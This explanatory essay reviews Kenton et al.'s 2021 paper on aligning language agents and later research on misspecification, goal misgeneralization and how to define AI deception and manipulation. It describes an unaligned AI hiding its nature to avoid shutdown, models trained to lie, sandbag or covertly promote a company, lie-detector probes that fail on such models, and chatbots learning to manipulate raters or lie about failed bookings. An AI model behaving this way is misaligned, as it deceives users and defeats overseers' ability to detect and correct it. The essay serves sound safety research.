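# "Alignment of Language Agents" (Kenton et al., 2021): misspecification, deception and manipulation

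## What the paper argues: text-only systems can do harm when designers specify them wrongly

*Alignment of Language Agents* is a paper about the safety of AI systems that act only by producing text. Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it in March 2021. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word). The researchers expected such systems to be used in important settings soon. They argued that a designer's honest mistakes could lead such a system to deceive or manipulate people, produce harmful content, or score well on a stated objective while failing at the real task.

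The paper belongs to research on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. Most of that research had focused on systems that act in a physical or simulated world, such as cleaning robots and agents in video games or small grid worlds. Kenton and colleagues call this kind of system a delegate agent, because it acts on a person's behalf. They define a language agent as a machine learning system whose only action is to output natural-language text. GPT-3 and programs that learn by trial and error to play text-based games both count. ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot that matched patterns in the user's sentences, does not, because it didn't learn from data.

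The phrase "language agent" has since changed its meaning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, use it for a system that pursues goals on its own by repeatedly calling a language model. Since about 2023 most writers have meant something like this, a language model with tools and memory. Leading models now run code and operate other software, which puts them closer to what the 2021 paper called a delegate agent. Kenton and colleagues conceded that the line between language agents and delegate agents was fuzzy, since anyone could connect a language agent's outputs to physical machinery.

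### Why text-only output does not guarantee safety

The paper disputes a claim by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read list of research problems. They wrote that systems which only give recommendations, "such as speech systems, typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrasted these with machines that control industrial processes, which can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Their view is reasonable, because a person can ignore bad advice from a system that only talks.

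To argue that text-only systems can do harm, Kenton and colleagues draw on *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which analyses an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. One reason is that a sufficiently intelligent system could persuade its keepers to give it more freedom. The hypothetical Oracle has at least human intelligence and is confined to one physical site. Its operators can reset it, and it gets its background information from a read-only source.

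Kenton and colleagues call this work foundational for theirs but drop two of its assumptions. Their language agents may do more than answer questions, and they need not be as intelligent as a human. I think dropping the intelligence requirement matters more, because it makes the argument apply to systems that already existed.

 A mediocre system does not have to outwit anyone to do harm. Somebody only has to believe a wrong answer and act on it.

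The person in the middle is therefore a safeguard only as far as that person can judge the text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about current systems, noting that people and other software can turn a model's outputs into actions even when the model has no direct access to anything. This establishes a route to harm but does not show that text-only systems are as dangerous as systems that act, and Kenton and colleagues never claimed that they are. They call language agents "arguably safer" and give that as a reason to start with them, since a more restricted agent should be easier to control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists limits on an agent's ability to influence the world among its recommended safeguards. The comparison that Amodei and colleagues drew in 2016 therefore holds up, but it does not imply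 that text-only systems need little attention.

### What the paper means by alignment, and what it leaves out

Kenton and colleagues define the alignment problem as how to create an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". They leave mostly open which humans, and which of their wants, should count. Under an alternative definition, the agent must *intend* to do what a human wants, but they point out that nobody knows how to express an AI system's intention mathematically, and that asking the system would not settle the question because its answer might be untrustworthy. For the same reasons, their definition of deception does not refer to intent.

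Two more terms come from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues. The base objective is the quantity that training optimizes, such as prediction error or reward. A trained model may also pursue a goal of its own, called the mesa-objective, which can match the base objective throughout training but differ from it in new situations.

The paper covers only direct harms that are the fault of the system's designers. It excludes malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation, as well as job loss, the unequal distribution of benefits, and poor performance for speakers of some languages and dialects. It also excludes users' misunderstandings and the undue trust people may place in a machine that talks like a person. Excluding trust fits poorly with the main argument, because a text-only system does most of its harm through people who believe it. The size of the harm therefore depends heavily on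 trust, even when the designer is at fault.

"Alignment of Language Agents" uses "specification" to mean nearly everything a designer supplies. For a reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, this includes the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm. Misspecification is a gap between what the designer intended and implemented. The paper considers misspecification in the data, the training process and the requirements for unfamiliar situations, and notes that this list may be incomplete.

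### Data

Data can mislead a system in several ways. A reward function may contain a bug or omit something the designer did not foresee, which can lead to reward gaming. If a language agent trains with simulated humans, it may learn their quirks and then do badly with real ones.

The main example of misspecification is the text from which language models learn. Developers take enormous quantities of it from the web, largely through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and nobody can read it all first. The model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so it picks up the errors and prejudices in the text along with everything else. GPT-3's developers tried to improve the data with an automatic filter that favoured pages resembling a curated collection, but Kenton and colleagues noted evidence of bias in that collection too.

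Kenton et al. expected filters to stay imperfect, and later work supports this. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites findings that 2–6% of pages in Common Crawl contain hate speech and that such content survives conventional filtering. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. One such page had reached FineWeb, a public training dataset, where the language filter rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. A single page will not hurt a model, but this one shows how nonsense can pass a filter that works correctly. The filter checked only the language, and nothing else had checked whether the text made sense.

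Kenton and colleagues also predicted that language models would soon train on text that other language models had written. They expected developers to scrape this text from the web by accident, creating a feedback loop that would make models more confident in their own outputs.

The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about a tenth of a random sample of 10,000 pages showed strong signs of AI authorship. Pew Research Center put the share at 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but only 10–15% of pages in a crawl carry a date, so that figure does not describe the web as a whole. The method also produces some false positives. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) shows that it flagged about 1% of .com pages in January 2021, almost two years before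 ChatGPT.

It is harder to say whether this damages later models. Researchers worry about model collapse, a decline over successive generations of models as each learns from the output of the one before. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a pessimistic conclusion. In a simplified mathematical model, it finds that the error on real data includes, besides the usual bias and variance, a third part that comes from mixing in synthetic data. This part persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a synthetic share of 0.1% can be enough to halt further improvement. "Collapse" in this sense means that progress stalls, which is much milder than a model degrading into gibberish.

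*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that much depends on whether new synthetic text replaces the old data or accumulates beside it. Suppose every generation adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start. If the new text replaces the old, the human share drops to zero after one round. If it accumulates, the human share falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, but the human text never disappears. For the accumulating case, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood estimation, the statistical principle behind next-word training, can avoid collapse even as the human share approaches zero. The proof needs standard assumptions and a sample size that grows slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions don't hold and collapse comes arbitrarily fast.

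*ForTIFAI* (2025) provides some indirect support for the mechanism Kenton and colleagues had in mind. It describes a training method that skips the words a model already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapsing, which suggests that reinforcing confident predictions contributes to collapse.

Evidence from realistic training is still sparse compared with the theory. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) calls large-scale results limited, and its own experiments cover only one round of training on synthetic text, while the concern is about many rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how developers have begun to use synthetic data deliberately because human writing does not meet their demand for text. The 2021 paper was right that models would learn from one another's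 output, but it described this as an accident. A developer who deliberately mixes in synthetic text and keeps the human text has not obviously misspecified anything.

### Training process

A designer can have perfectly good data and still choose a training method that teaches the wrong thing. The paper's illustration comes from a 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong about agents that people sometimes interrupt. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, both estimate Q(s, a), the long-run reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

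- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the best action available in the next situation
- SARSA: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), taking the action that actually comes next

Here *r* is the reward just received and γ discounts future rewards. A robot's quickest route might run through a corridor where a supervisor often overrides it and makes it wait. SARSA includes the forced waiting in the corridor's value, so the robot learns to take another route. Q-learning values the corridor by the best action available there, so the interruptions don't affect what it learns.

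Neither SARSA nor Q-learning is wrong in itself, but either can be the wrong choice for what a designer wants. A designer who wants the robot to ignore interruptions would be mistaken to pick SARSA, and inspecting the data would not reveal the mistake. Q-learning would be the wrong choice if the system is meant to learn from being overruled.

The paper's other example, which is closer to language, is a system that answers questions about the future and is scored on how well its answers match what happens. If people act on those answers, a forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that makes it fail. Training of this kind rewards predictions that make themselves true, whether or not anyone wanted the outcome. The danger arises when developers score a system on events that its answers can influence. Ordinary training on a fixed collection of text does not have this problem, because other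 people have already written the text and the model's predictions cannot change it. Kenton and colleagues point to earlier proposals for changing the training process to remove the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

### Distributional shift

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and in use. The designer may never have considered the new situations, or may not know how to specify what the system should do in them. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by the programmer Kevin Lacker, who asked GPT-3 nonsense questions in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). The model answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit.

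Changing the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue, fixed much of this. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and included a couple of examples. Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) tested an expanded version, which caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions but also rejected 7 of 36 sensible ones. Kenton and colleagues write that many nonsense questions still received nonsense answers, but in Sabeti's tally most of the errors were rejections of sensible questions. For instance, the prompt contained a nonsense question about rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 then refused to explain why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Davis (2022) suspected that a similar prompt was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, which is consistent with the rainbow error.

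This weakness persisted after GPT-3. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, described by the model-comparison site Arena, asks AI models 100 nonsense questions written in plausible technical language. Across 88 model configurations, clear rejection rates ranged from 2% to 91%, though the tested models are no longer the newest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, but it was also one of the three models that graded the answers, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. The spread is too wide to attribute to the graders. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, likewise found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions.

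The GPT-3 example fits less clearly under distributional shift. GPT-3 was trained to continue text plausibly. Lacker's prompt opened with five sensible questions, each followed by a confident answer, so another confident answer was a plausible continuation. Cammarata similarly observed that the model was not trying to be right. On this reading, GPT-3 did well at its base objective, and the problem was that predicting text differs from telling the truth.

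### A correct specification and a wrong goal

Kenton later co-wrote the paper that most challenges this part of the scheme. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) argues that a system can end up with the wrong goal even when its specification is correct. Two models can both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and a developer cannot tell from that data which one training has produced. In goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue a goal nobody intended.

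In one example, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed that bot too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the mounting penalties. The reward had been correct throughout, but during training, following the bot had also meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

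Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with a question to the user about the values of two unknown variables, followed by the sum. When the researchers entered 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still responded with a question, "What's 6?", because every example had included one. GPT-3 may have answered nonsense questions for the same reason, since every question in Lacker's prompt had an answer. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a small adjustment, such as a new prompt, brings out the ability, and Sabeti's test came close to showing that GPT-3 meets this standard.

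Kenton and colleagues could reply that a designer who trains an agent only alongside expert bots has misspecified the training environment, which their notion of specification includes. They also discuss underspecification and mesa-objectives in connection with distributional shift, so they had not overlooked the phenomenon. But if every gap in training experience counts as a misspecification, the word applies to any failure that different training would have prevented, and it no longer helps to explain why a particular failure happened.

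The right fix depends on whether the reward is wrong or the agent has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where it could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. When trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this without any change to the reward. If the reward had been wrong, longer episodes would only have given the agent more practice at the wrong task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that measures that normally improve generalization can backfire when an agent has learned the wrong goal, because they may make it better at planning towards that goal.

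Other authors keep the two causes apart. Amodei and colleagues had already distinguished a wrong objective from a correct one that a system learns badly from poor or insufficient data, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as separate problems that can occur together. Kenton and colleagues define misspecification as a mismatch between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. A survey, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), credits them with a broader definition, a mismatch between a system's intended and actual behaviour, under which every misbehaving system is misspecified.

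The wide sense of "misspecification" is a useful reminder that designers are responsible for the whole training set-up, but it is a weak diagnosis, and "misgeneralization" is the better name where the feedback was right. With real language models, however, it can be hard to tell whether the feedback was right. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative regardless. But OpenAI had also told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred this kind of answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

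## Does a system need intentions to deceive?

Kenton and colleagues borrowed a definition of deception from biology that does not require intent. Deception usually means misleading someone on purpose, but that definition is of little use for an AI system if nobody can measure its purposes. Biologists have the same problem with animals. An opossum that plays dead can fool a predator whether or not it has any notion of what the predator thinks. Functional deception depends on how a signal affects the receiver and whether the signaler gains, while intentional deception requires the signaler to be trying to cause a false belief.

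### The definition, clause by clause

Kenton and colleagues start from a 2005 definition by the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki and add a few words to its first clause. A signaler deceives a receiver if:

1. the receiver registers something, Y, from the signaler, and Y may be the absence of a signal;
2. the receiver's response benefits the signaler, and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
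3. X is false.

A hotel chain might train a sales assistant by giving it one point of reward per booking. A customer asks about a room, and the assistant replies that only one is left (Y). The customer books at once instead of comparing prices, which makes sense if the hotel is nearly full (X). The assistant earns its point, but forty rooms are free. We can conclude that the assistant deceived the customer without knowing what it was trying to do.

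The added words cover withheld signals, which Searcy and Nowicki left out because researchers had mostly called them deceptive in cooperative situations, and biologists do not expect cooperation between rivals or prospective mates. But Kenton and colleagues want AI systems to cooperate with people. It also counts as deception, then, if the assistant fails to mention that builders will be drilling outside the window and the customer takes its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Every answer leaves something out, so the clause needs a standard for what a customer can expect to be told, and the paper does not supply one.

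White lies also count as deception, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the receiver ends up better off. The customer may have been deceived even if they love the room. Kenton and colleagues would rather know when an AI system's statements are untrue, and they expect it can usually help people without lying.

The benefit clause separates deception from error. If the assistant wrongly says that the hotel is full, the customer leaves and the assistant loses the reward, so the statement is a mistake rather than deception. This distinction is useful because errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all, but they choose the reward and can stop false statements from earning it. They can also measure the reward directly, whereas a biologist has to estimate evolutionary fitness.

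But some mistakes earn a reward. Suppose the hotel's database is out of date and shows one free room. The assistant repeats this, the customer books the room, and the assistant is rewarded. This meets every clause of the definition of deception, although the fault lies in the database and changing the reward would not fix it.

### What benefits a text predictor?

The benefit clause also fits poorly with GPT-3, the paper's main example of a language agent. A model trained only to predict text minimizes a loss of the form

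L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the words of a text that already exists. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to each word that actually comes next. Nothing a reader does later enters the sum. Such a model might continue a swindler's letter so well that a reader sends money, and its loss would be exactly what it was before. If "benefit" means a better score on the base objective, a pure text predictor cannot deceive anyone, and all its falsehoods are errors.

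Kenton and colleagues offer a second reading, in which the benefit is to the model's mesa-objective, the goal it pursues itself, as inferred from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, objects that the first reading is too narrow and that the second brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to AI systems. Both objections seem right, though the first matters less for present-day assistants, because their developers train them further on human ratings and a rater's response does affect the reward. But the reward exists only during training. Once the hotel has deployed its assistant and stopped training it, a booking produces no reward, so "benefits the signaler" has to mean that training rewarded responses of this kind.

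### The shutdown game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, turned the functional idea into mathematics. In their main example, an AI is aligned with a human (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), with equal probability. The AI knows which it is and the human does not. The AI then helps the human (D_S = 1) or doesn't (D_S = −1). The human sees this and leaves the AI running (D_T = 1) or shuts it down (D_T = −1). Their payoffs are:

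- AI: V·D_S + 10·D_T
- Human: V·D_T

An unaligned AI would therefore rather not help, but it cares ten times as much about staying on. If the human shuts down any AI that does not help, the outcomes are:

| AI | What it does | Human's response | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Helps | Leaves it running | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 |
| Unaligned, open | Does not help | Shuts it down | 1 − 10 = −9 | 1 |
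| Unaligned, concealing | Helps | Leaves it running | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 |

Concealment raises the unaligned AI's payoff by 18 points and lowers the human's by 2. It is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. This equilibrium depends on a tie between the human's two options. When every AI helps, the human cannot tell which ones are aligned, and with equal numbers of aligned and unaligned AIs, the human expects zero from either option. If unaligned AIs were even slightly more common, the human would do better to shut down every AI.

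Ward and colleagues test whether the AI has an incentive to deceive, without referring to beliefs, by comparing this game with one in which the human can see V. In that version, the human shuts down exactly the unaligned AIs, whatever the AI does. In the original game, the human never shuts anything down. The AI therefore influences the human only because the human can't see V, and the human acts differently than an informed person would.

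The formal version by Ward and colleagues also covers more than the 2021 definition does. In another of their examples, an AI earns a point for accurately predicting whether a diamond is in a vault, but it answers in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, so the human has to guess. Ward and colleagues count this as an incentive to deceive that arises as a side effect of pursuing accuracy. The 2021 definition's benefit clause would rule out deception here, because the human's guess does not affect the AI's payoff. The formal version can cover a text predictor that misleads people as a by-product, but it no longer distinguishes deception from error.

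Ward and colleagues called this generality both a strength and a weakness. They suggested using a causal account of intention to separate influence that the AI has an incentive to exert from influence that is only a side effect. In 2023, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli published a new definition with Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the 2021 paper. Under the new definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

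The causal account suggested in 2022 is closer to the functional view than it seems. Under that account, the concealing AI in the shutdown game would count as deceiving intentionally because its payoff depends on what the human does, while the vault AI would not. The benefit clause already required something very similar. The larger change is the added reference to the deceiver's beliefs.

### Effects or beliefs

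Tarsney goes further than Kenton and colleagues in defining deception without reference to the system's mental states. On this account, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where they have seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think. If someone thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true but would settle on 80% after proper research, a statement that lowers their estimate to 30% is deceptive.

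This definition covers misleading truths, such as a car advertisement that mentions one safety award and omits a rival's better one. It doesn't require that the system benefit or that an outside judge decide what is true. Tarsney argues that a system able to talk people into harmful choices is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". However, the definition doesn't handle private facts well. If a hotel's room count is not public, a true statement that one room is left could move a customer away from what public information supports, and so would count as deceptive if the definition is read literally.

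*AI Deception*, a large survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), also adopts the functional view and sets intention aside. Yet its third condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's, and allows that the receiver's belief may be true. The out-of-date database then sensibly doesn't count as deception, since the assistant and the customer have the same wrong number. But applying this condition requires knowing what the system believes, which is much of what a functional definition was supposed to avoid.

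Thormann's draft paper, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that a definition of deception must refer to the system's beliefs. Thormann imagines a language model that has wrongly learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks whether there is one, the model says yes and links to a forum post, which convinces the user. This is deceptive under Tarsney's definition, and also under the 2021 definition if training rewarded convincing answers. To Thormann it seems like an honest mistake, because the model's answer matched its internal representation of the facts.

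Thormann's alternative uses simplified versions of belief and desire, defined by how they jointly guide behaviour. Even a thermostat has very limited versions of them. To deceive strategically, a system must represent a claim as false, have a desire-like state aimed at someone else believing it, and represent its own behaviour as a way to bring about that belief. A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions because it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. Thormann accepts that the seahorse case might be deception in some minimal sense, but argues that systems that keep track of their listeners are more dangerous because they can tailor a falsehood to each listener.

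Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a different objection using a machine that flips two coins. One determines whether it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it outputs a plan to trade and keep quiet about it. This looks like deceit, but a coin flip produced the silence, regardless of whether silence was advantageous.

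If the machine keeps its profits by staying silent, the coins can satisfy the 2021 definition too. But when Kenton and colleagues reuse the benefit clause for manipulation, they explain that it should capture behaviour the objective systematically encourages and exclude accidents. On that reading, the benefit has to help explain why the system sends the signal. This excludes the coins, and it also excludes the out-of-date database, because the assistant would have repeated the wrong number under any reward. The opossum still counts as deceptive, because playing dead spread by fooling predators. The seahorse answer is an error if the model copied the forums, and deception if rewards for convincing answers produced it. A single transcript can therefore no longer establish whether a system deceived.

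If training rewards a model for a falsehood until the model represents it as true, this still counts as deception under the functional definition but not under Thormann's. The functional label is the useful one for a developer deciding whether to change the reward, but it is misleading for an investigator who wants to know whether the model is hiding something.

Experiments can test part of how deception works, such as whether a system responds to what its listener knows, without settling what a mind is. Shkolnikov had two open-weight models play a trading system that had used a secret tip about a merger, and measured how strongly each favoured hiding this from its manager. With no money at stake, Gemma 4 26B's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about the tip, and Qwen 3.6 27B's was 13 points higher. The models thus responded to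 what the listener knew, which a coin or a database does not do. The effect depended heavily on wording, shrinking to 8 points and 1 point respectively for negatively framed questions. Shkolnikov also found that giving the models a motive produced much less concealment than spelling out the tactic, and does not conclude that either model had a deceptive aim of its own.

### Detecting lies

In 2021, Kenton and colleagues knew of no work on detecting deception in general AI-written text. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper, has since helped test several detection methods. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. This definition requires a belief but no intention to deceive. It is narrower than the 2021 definition because it excludes silence and statements that are true but misleading.

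The belief requirement makes testing difficult. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to repeat it as a reflex. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda raised this problem in 2025. Cooney and colleagues later examined seven existing families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If models are wrongly labelled as lying, a lie detector's score on them means little, whether it is high or low.

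They therefore trained 13 models of their own. Some secretly assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Others invent citations or deliberately do badly at maths in English. They kept only answers in which the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, showed the hidden belief. They also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar can reveal the speaker's gender. The gender models built on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as intended in 78% of these cases. The test is somewhat circular because proving a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, and it excludes lies that leave no trace.

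Three of their four detectors do not use the chain of thought. Two are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The Apollo probe uses activations recorded during the answer, and the Did-You-Lie probe uses activations recorded as the model replies when asked whether it lied. The third detector checks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Across 31 models that the researchers simply told to lie, detection improved as the models became more capable. Detection was much worse on the models trained to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. The first column covers the models from which the researchers built the trained liars.

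| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. This score overstates how well it detects lies, because the researchers had selected lies that were evident from the chain of thought.

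Part of the collapse comes from where the detectors draw the line between lies and honest answers. AUROC, the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, does not depend on that line, and both probes still reached 0.75 on the trained liars. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., October 2026) reported a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of the same models, using a probe that reads several layers of the network at once and was trained on 163,016 transcripts. The two studies used different questions and honest answers, so the probe may not account for the whole gap. The text that the probe processed also still included the chain of thought.

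With the chain of thought removed and one more model added, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies while wrongly flagging at most 2% of honest answers. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and using the probabilities it gave to yes and no, caught 39%. The probe caught only 5% of lies from the model that does badly at maths on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model does not always believe it has a hidden goal, because detection improved greatly once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

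The model they added supports that explanation. It promotes a fictional cloud company to customers whom the system prompt labels "enterprise", behaves normally towards "free" customers, and tells both that it has no hidden goal. The probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials but only 2% of the free ones, so an auditor who questioned this model only as a free customer would have found almost nothing.

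## When does influence become manipulation, and does training produce it?

A system can push someone towards a bad decision without telling them anything false, so Kenton and colleagues treat manipulation separately from deception. They imagine a person who wants to do one thing and a language agent that would gain if the person did another. The agent might flatter the person, make them feel guilty, suggest that their friends would disapprove, make them doubt their own judgment, or threaten to stop talking to them. Not everyone would call all of these manipulative. For instance, playing on someone's fears seems more acceptable if what they want to do is dangerous.

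### Three accounts and a definition that accepts them all

Philosophers don't agree on a theory of manipulation. Kenton and colleagues take three accounts from an encyclopedia article by the philosopher Robert Noggle and find a problem with each.

- **Bypassing reason.** Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity for rational deliberation, but it is unclear what counts as bypassing it. Graphic pictures of the damage that smoking does seem to work this way, and they are not obviously manipulative.
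- **Trickery.** A deceiver causes a false belief. On this account, a manipulator may instead cause some other faulty mental state, such as a misplaced desire or emotion. But charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail can all work on someone who has not fallen for a trick.
- **Pressure.** Here the manipulator imposes a cost on a person who refuses. This covers emotional blackmail but leaves out much of the trickery.

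"Alignment of Language Agents" defines a language agent's communication as manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the agent, and does so because the communication bypassed their rational deliberation, because they adopted a faulty mental state, or because the agent would make them worse off for not doing what it says. Like the paper's definition of deception, this one requires a benefit to the agent but not intent.

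Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot by giving it one point of reward for every message a user sends. A user says goodnight, and the chatbot replies that it won't talk to them tomorrow if they leave now. The user stays up another hour and keeps sending messages. This is manipulation, because the threat penalizes the user for leaving and the extra messages are what training rewarded. It need not be deception, because the threat may be true.

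Peer pressure and charm, which are also on the paper's list, fit its definition less well. With peer pressure, the person's friends impose the penalty, but the definition mentions only a penalty from the agent. Charm involves no penalty. If there is no trickery either, both can count as manipulation only because they bypass deliberation, the vaguest of the three conditions.

The definition also covers much that most people wouldn't call manipulation. A stop-smoking app that earns reward when users quit would count as manipulative if it showed them pictures of diseased lungs. So could a joke that briefly sets up a false belief for its punchline, or a story that plays on the reader's emotions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that some of these cases might not count if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment, but they concede that the definition's breadth is a notable downside.

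"Alignment of Language Agents" defines manipulation broadly because it takes a security engineer's approach, which is to identify every such behaviour, including the beneficial ones, and decide afterwards whether to act. This makes sense for monitoring, where a false alarm wastes a little time. It would work badly as a rule for training, since penalizing everything the definition covers would also discourage jokes and vivid health warnings.

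### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) examines four things that a definition of manipulation might require, but does not propose a definition.

The 2021 definition keeps *incentives* through its benefit clause. Carroll and colleagues object that a system's objective often doesn't reveal enough about where its behaviour comes from. A model may have learned guilt-tripping from novels and web forums in its training data, and may gain nothing from the user's response. The benefit clause misses this kind of manipulation, just as it implies that a pure text predictor can't deceive.

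"Alignment of Language Agents" leaves intent out of its definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They find a definition without intent too lax, because it would count a system as manipulative even if it tried actions at random and once hit on something covert, harmful and rewarding. But requiring intent means having to measure it, and researchers do not agree on how. One possible test, which draws on later work by Kenton and others, is to change how a system's actions affect a person and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

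The 2021 definition doesn't require manipulation to be covert, since an open threat qualifies. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They classify influence as persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and as coercion if people know about it but don't agree. The companion chatbot's threat would then be coercion. The 2021 definition blurs the line between manipulation and coercion, but it doesn't have to specify what a person must be unaware of. Few users understand how a chatbot works or how its developers trained it, so a loose standard for covertness would make almost everything it does covert.

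Carroll and colleagues read the 2021 definition's three conditions as specific kinds of harm. That seems a stretch, because Kenton and colleagues deliberately included influence that leaves people better off. Without a requirement that people end up worse off, the definition counts the smoking pictures as manipulation. Adding that requirement would mean working out how people would have fared without the influence and then judging which changes are bad, which is politically contentious when a news recommender shifts people's opinions. A definition also can't treat all intentional influence as manipulation, because a program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe. Tarsney counts influence as manipulation if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, but establishing what those choices would be is a similar problem.

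### Training a model on users' approval

Kenton and colleagues were particularly concerned about two forms of manipulation. A language agent might persuade a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as internet access or control of machinery. It might also manipulate the person who rates it into giving better ratings, which is called feedback tampering. As a possible remedy for tampering, they suggested that one person talk to the agent and another evaluate it.

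The closest test of feedback tampering comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using a method designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and repeated the process over several rounds. The conversations took place in four settings:

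| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the negative consequences |
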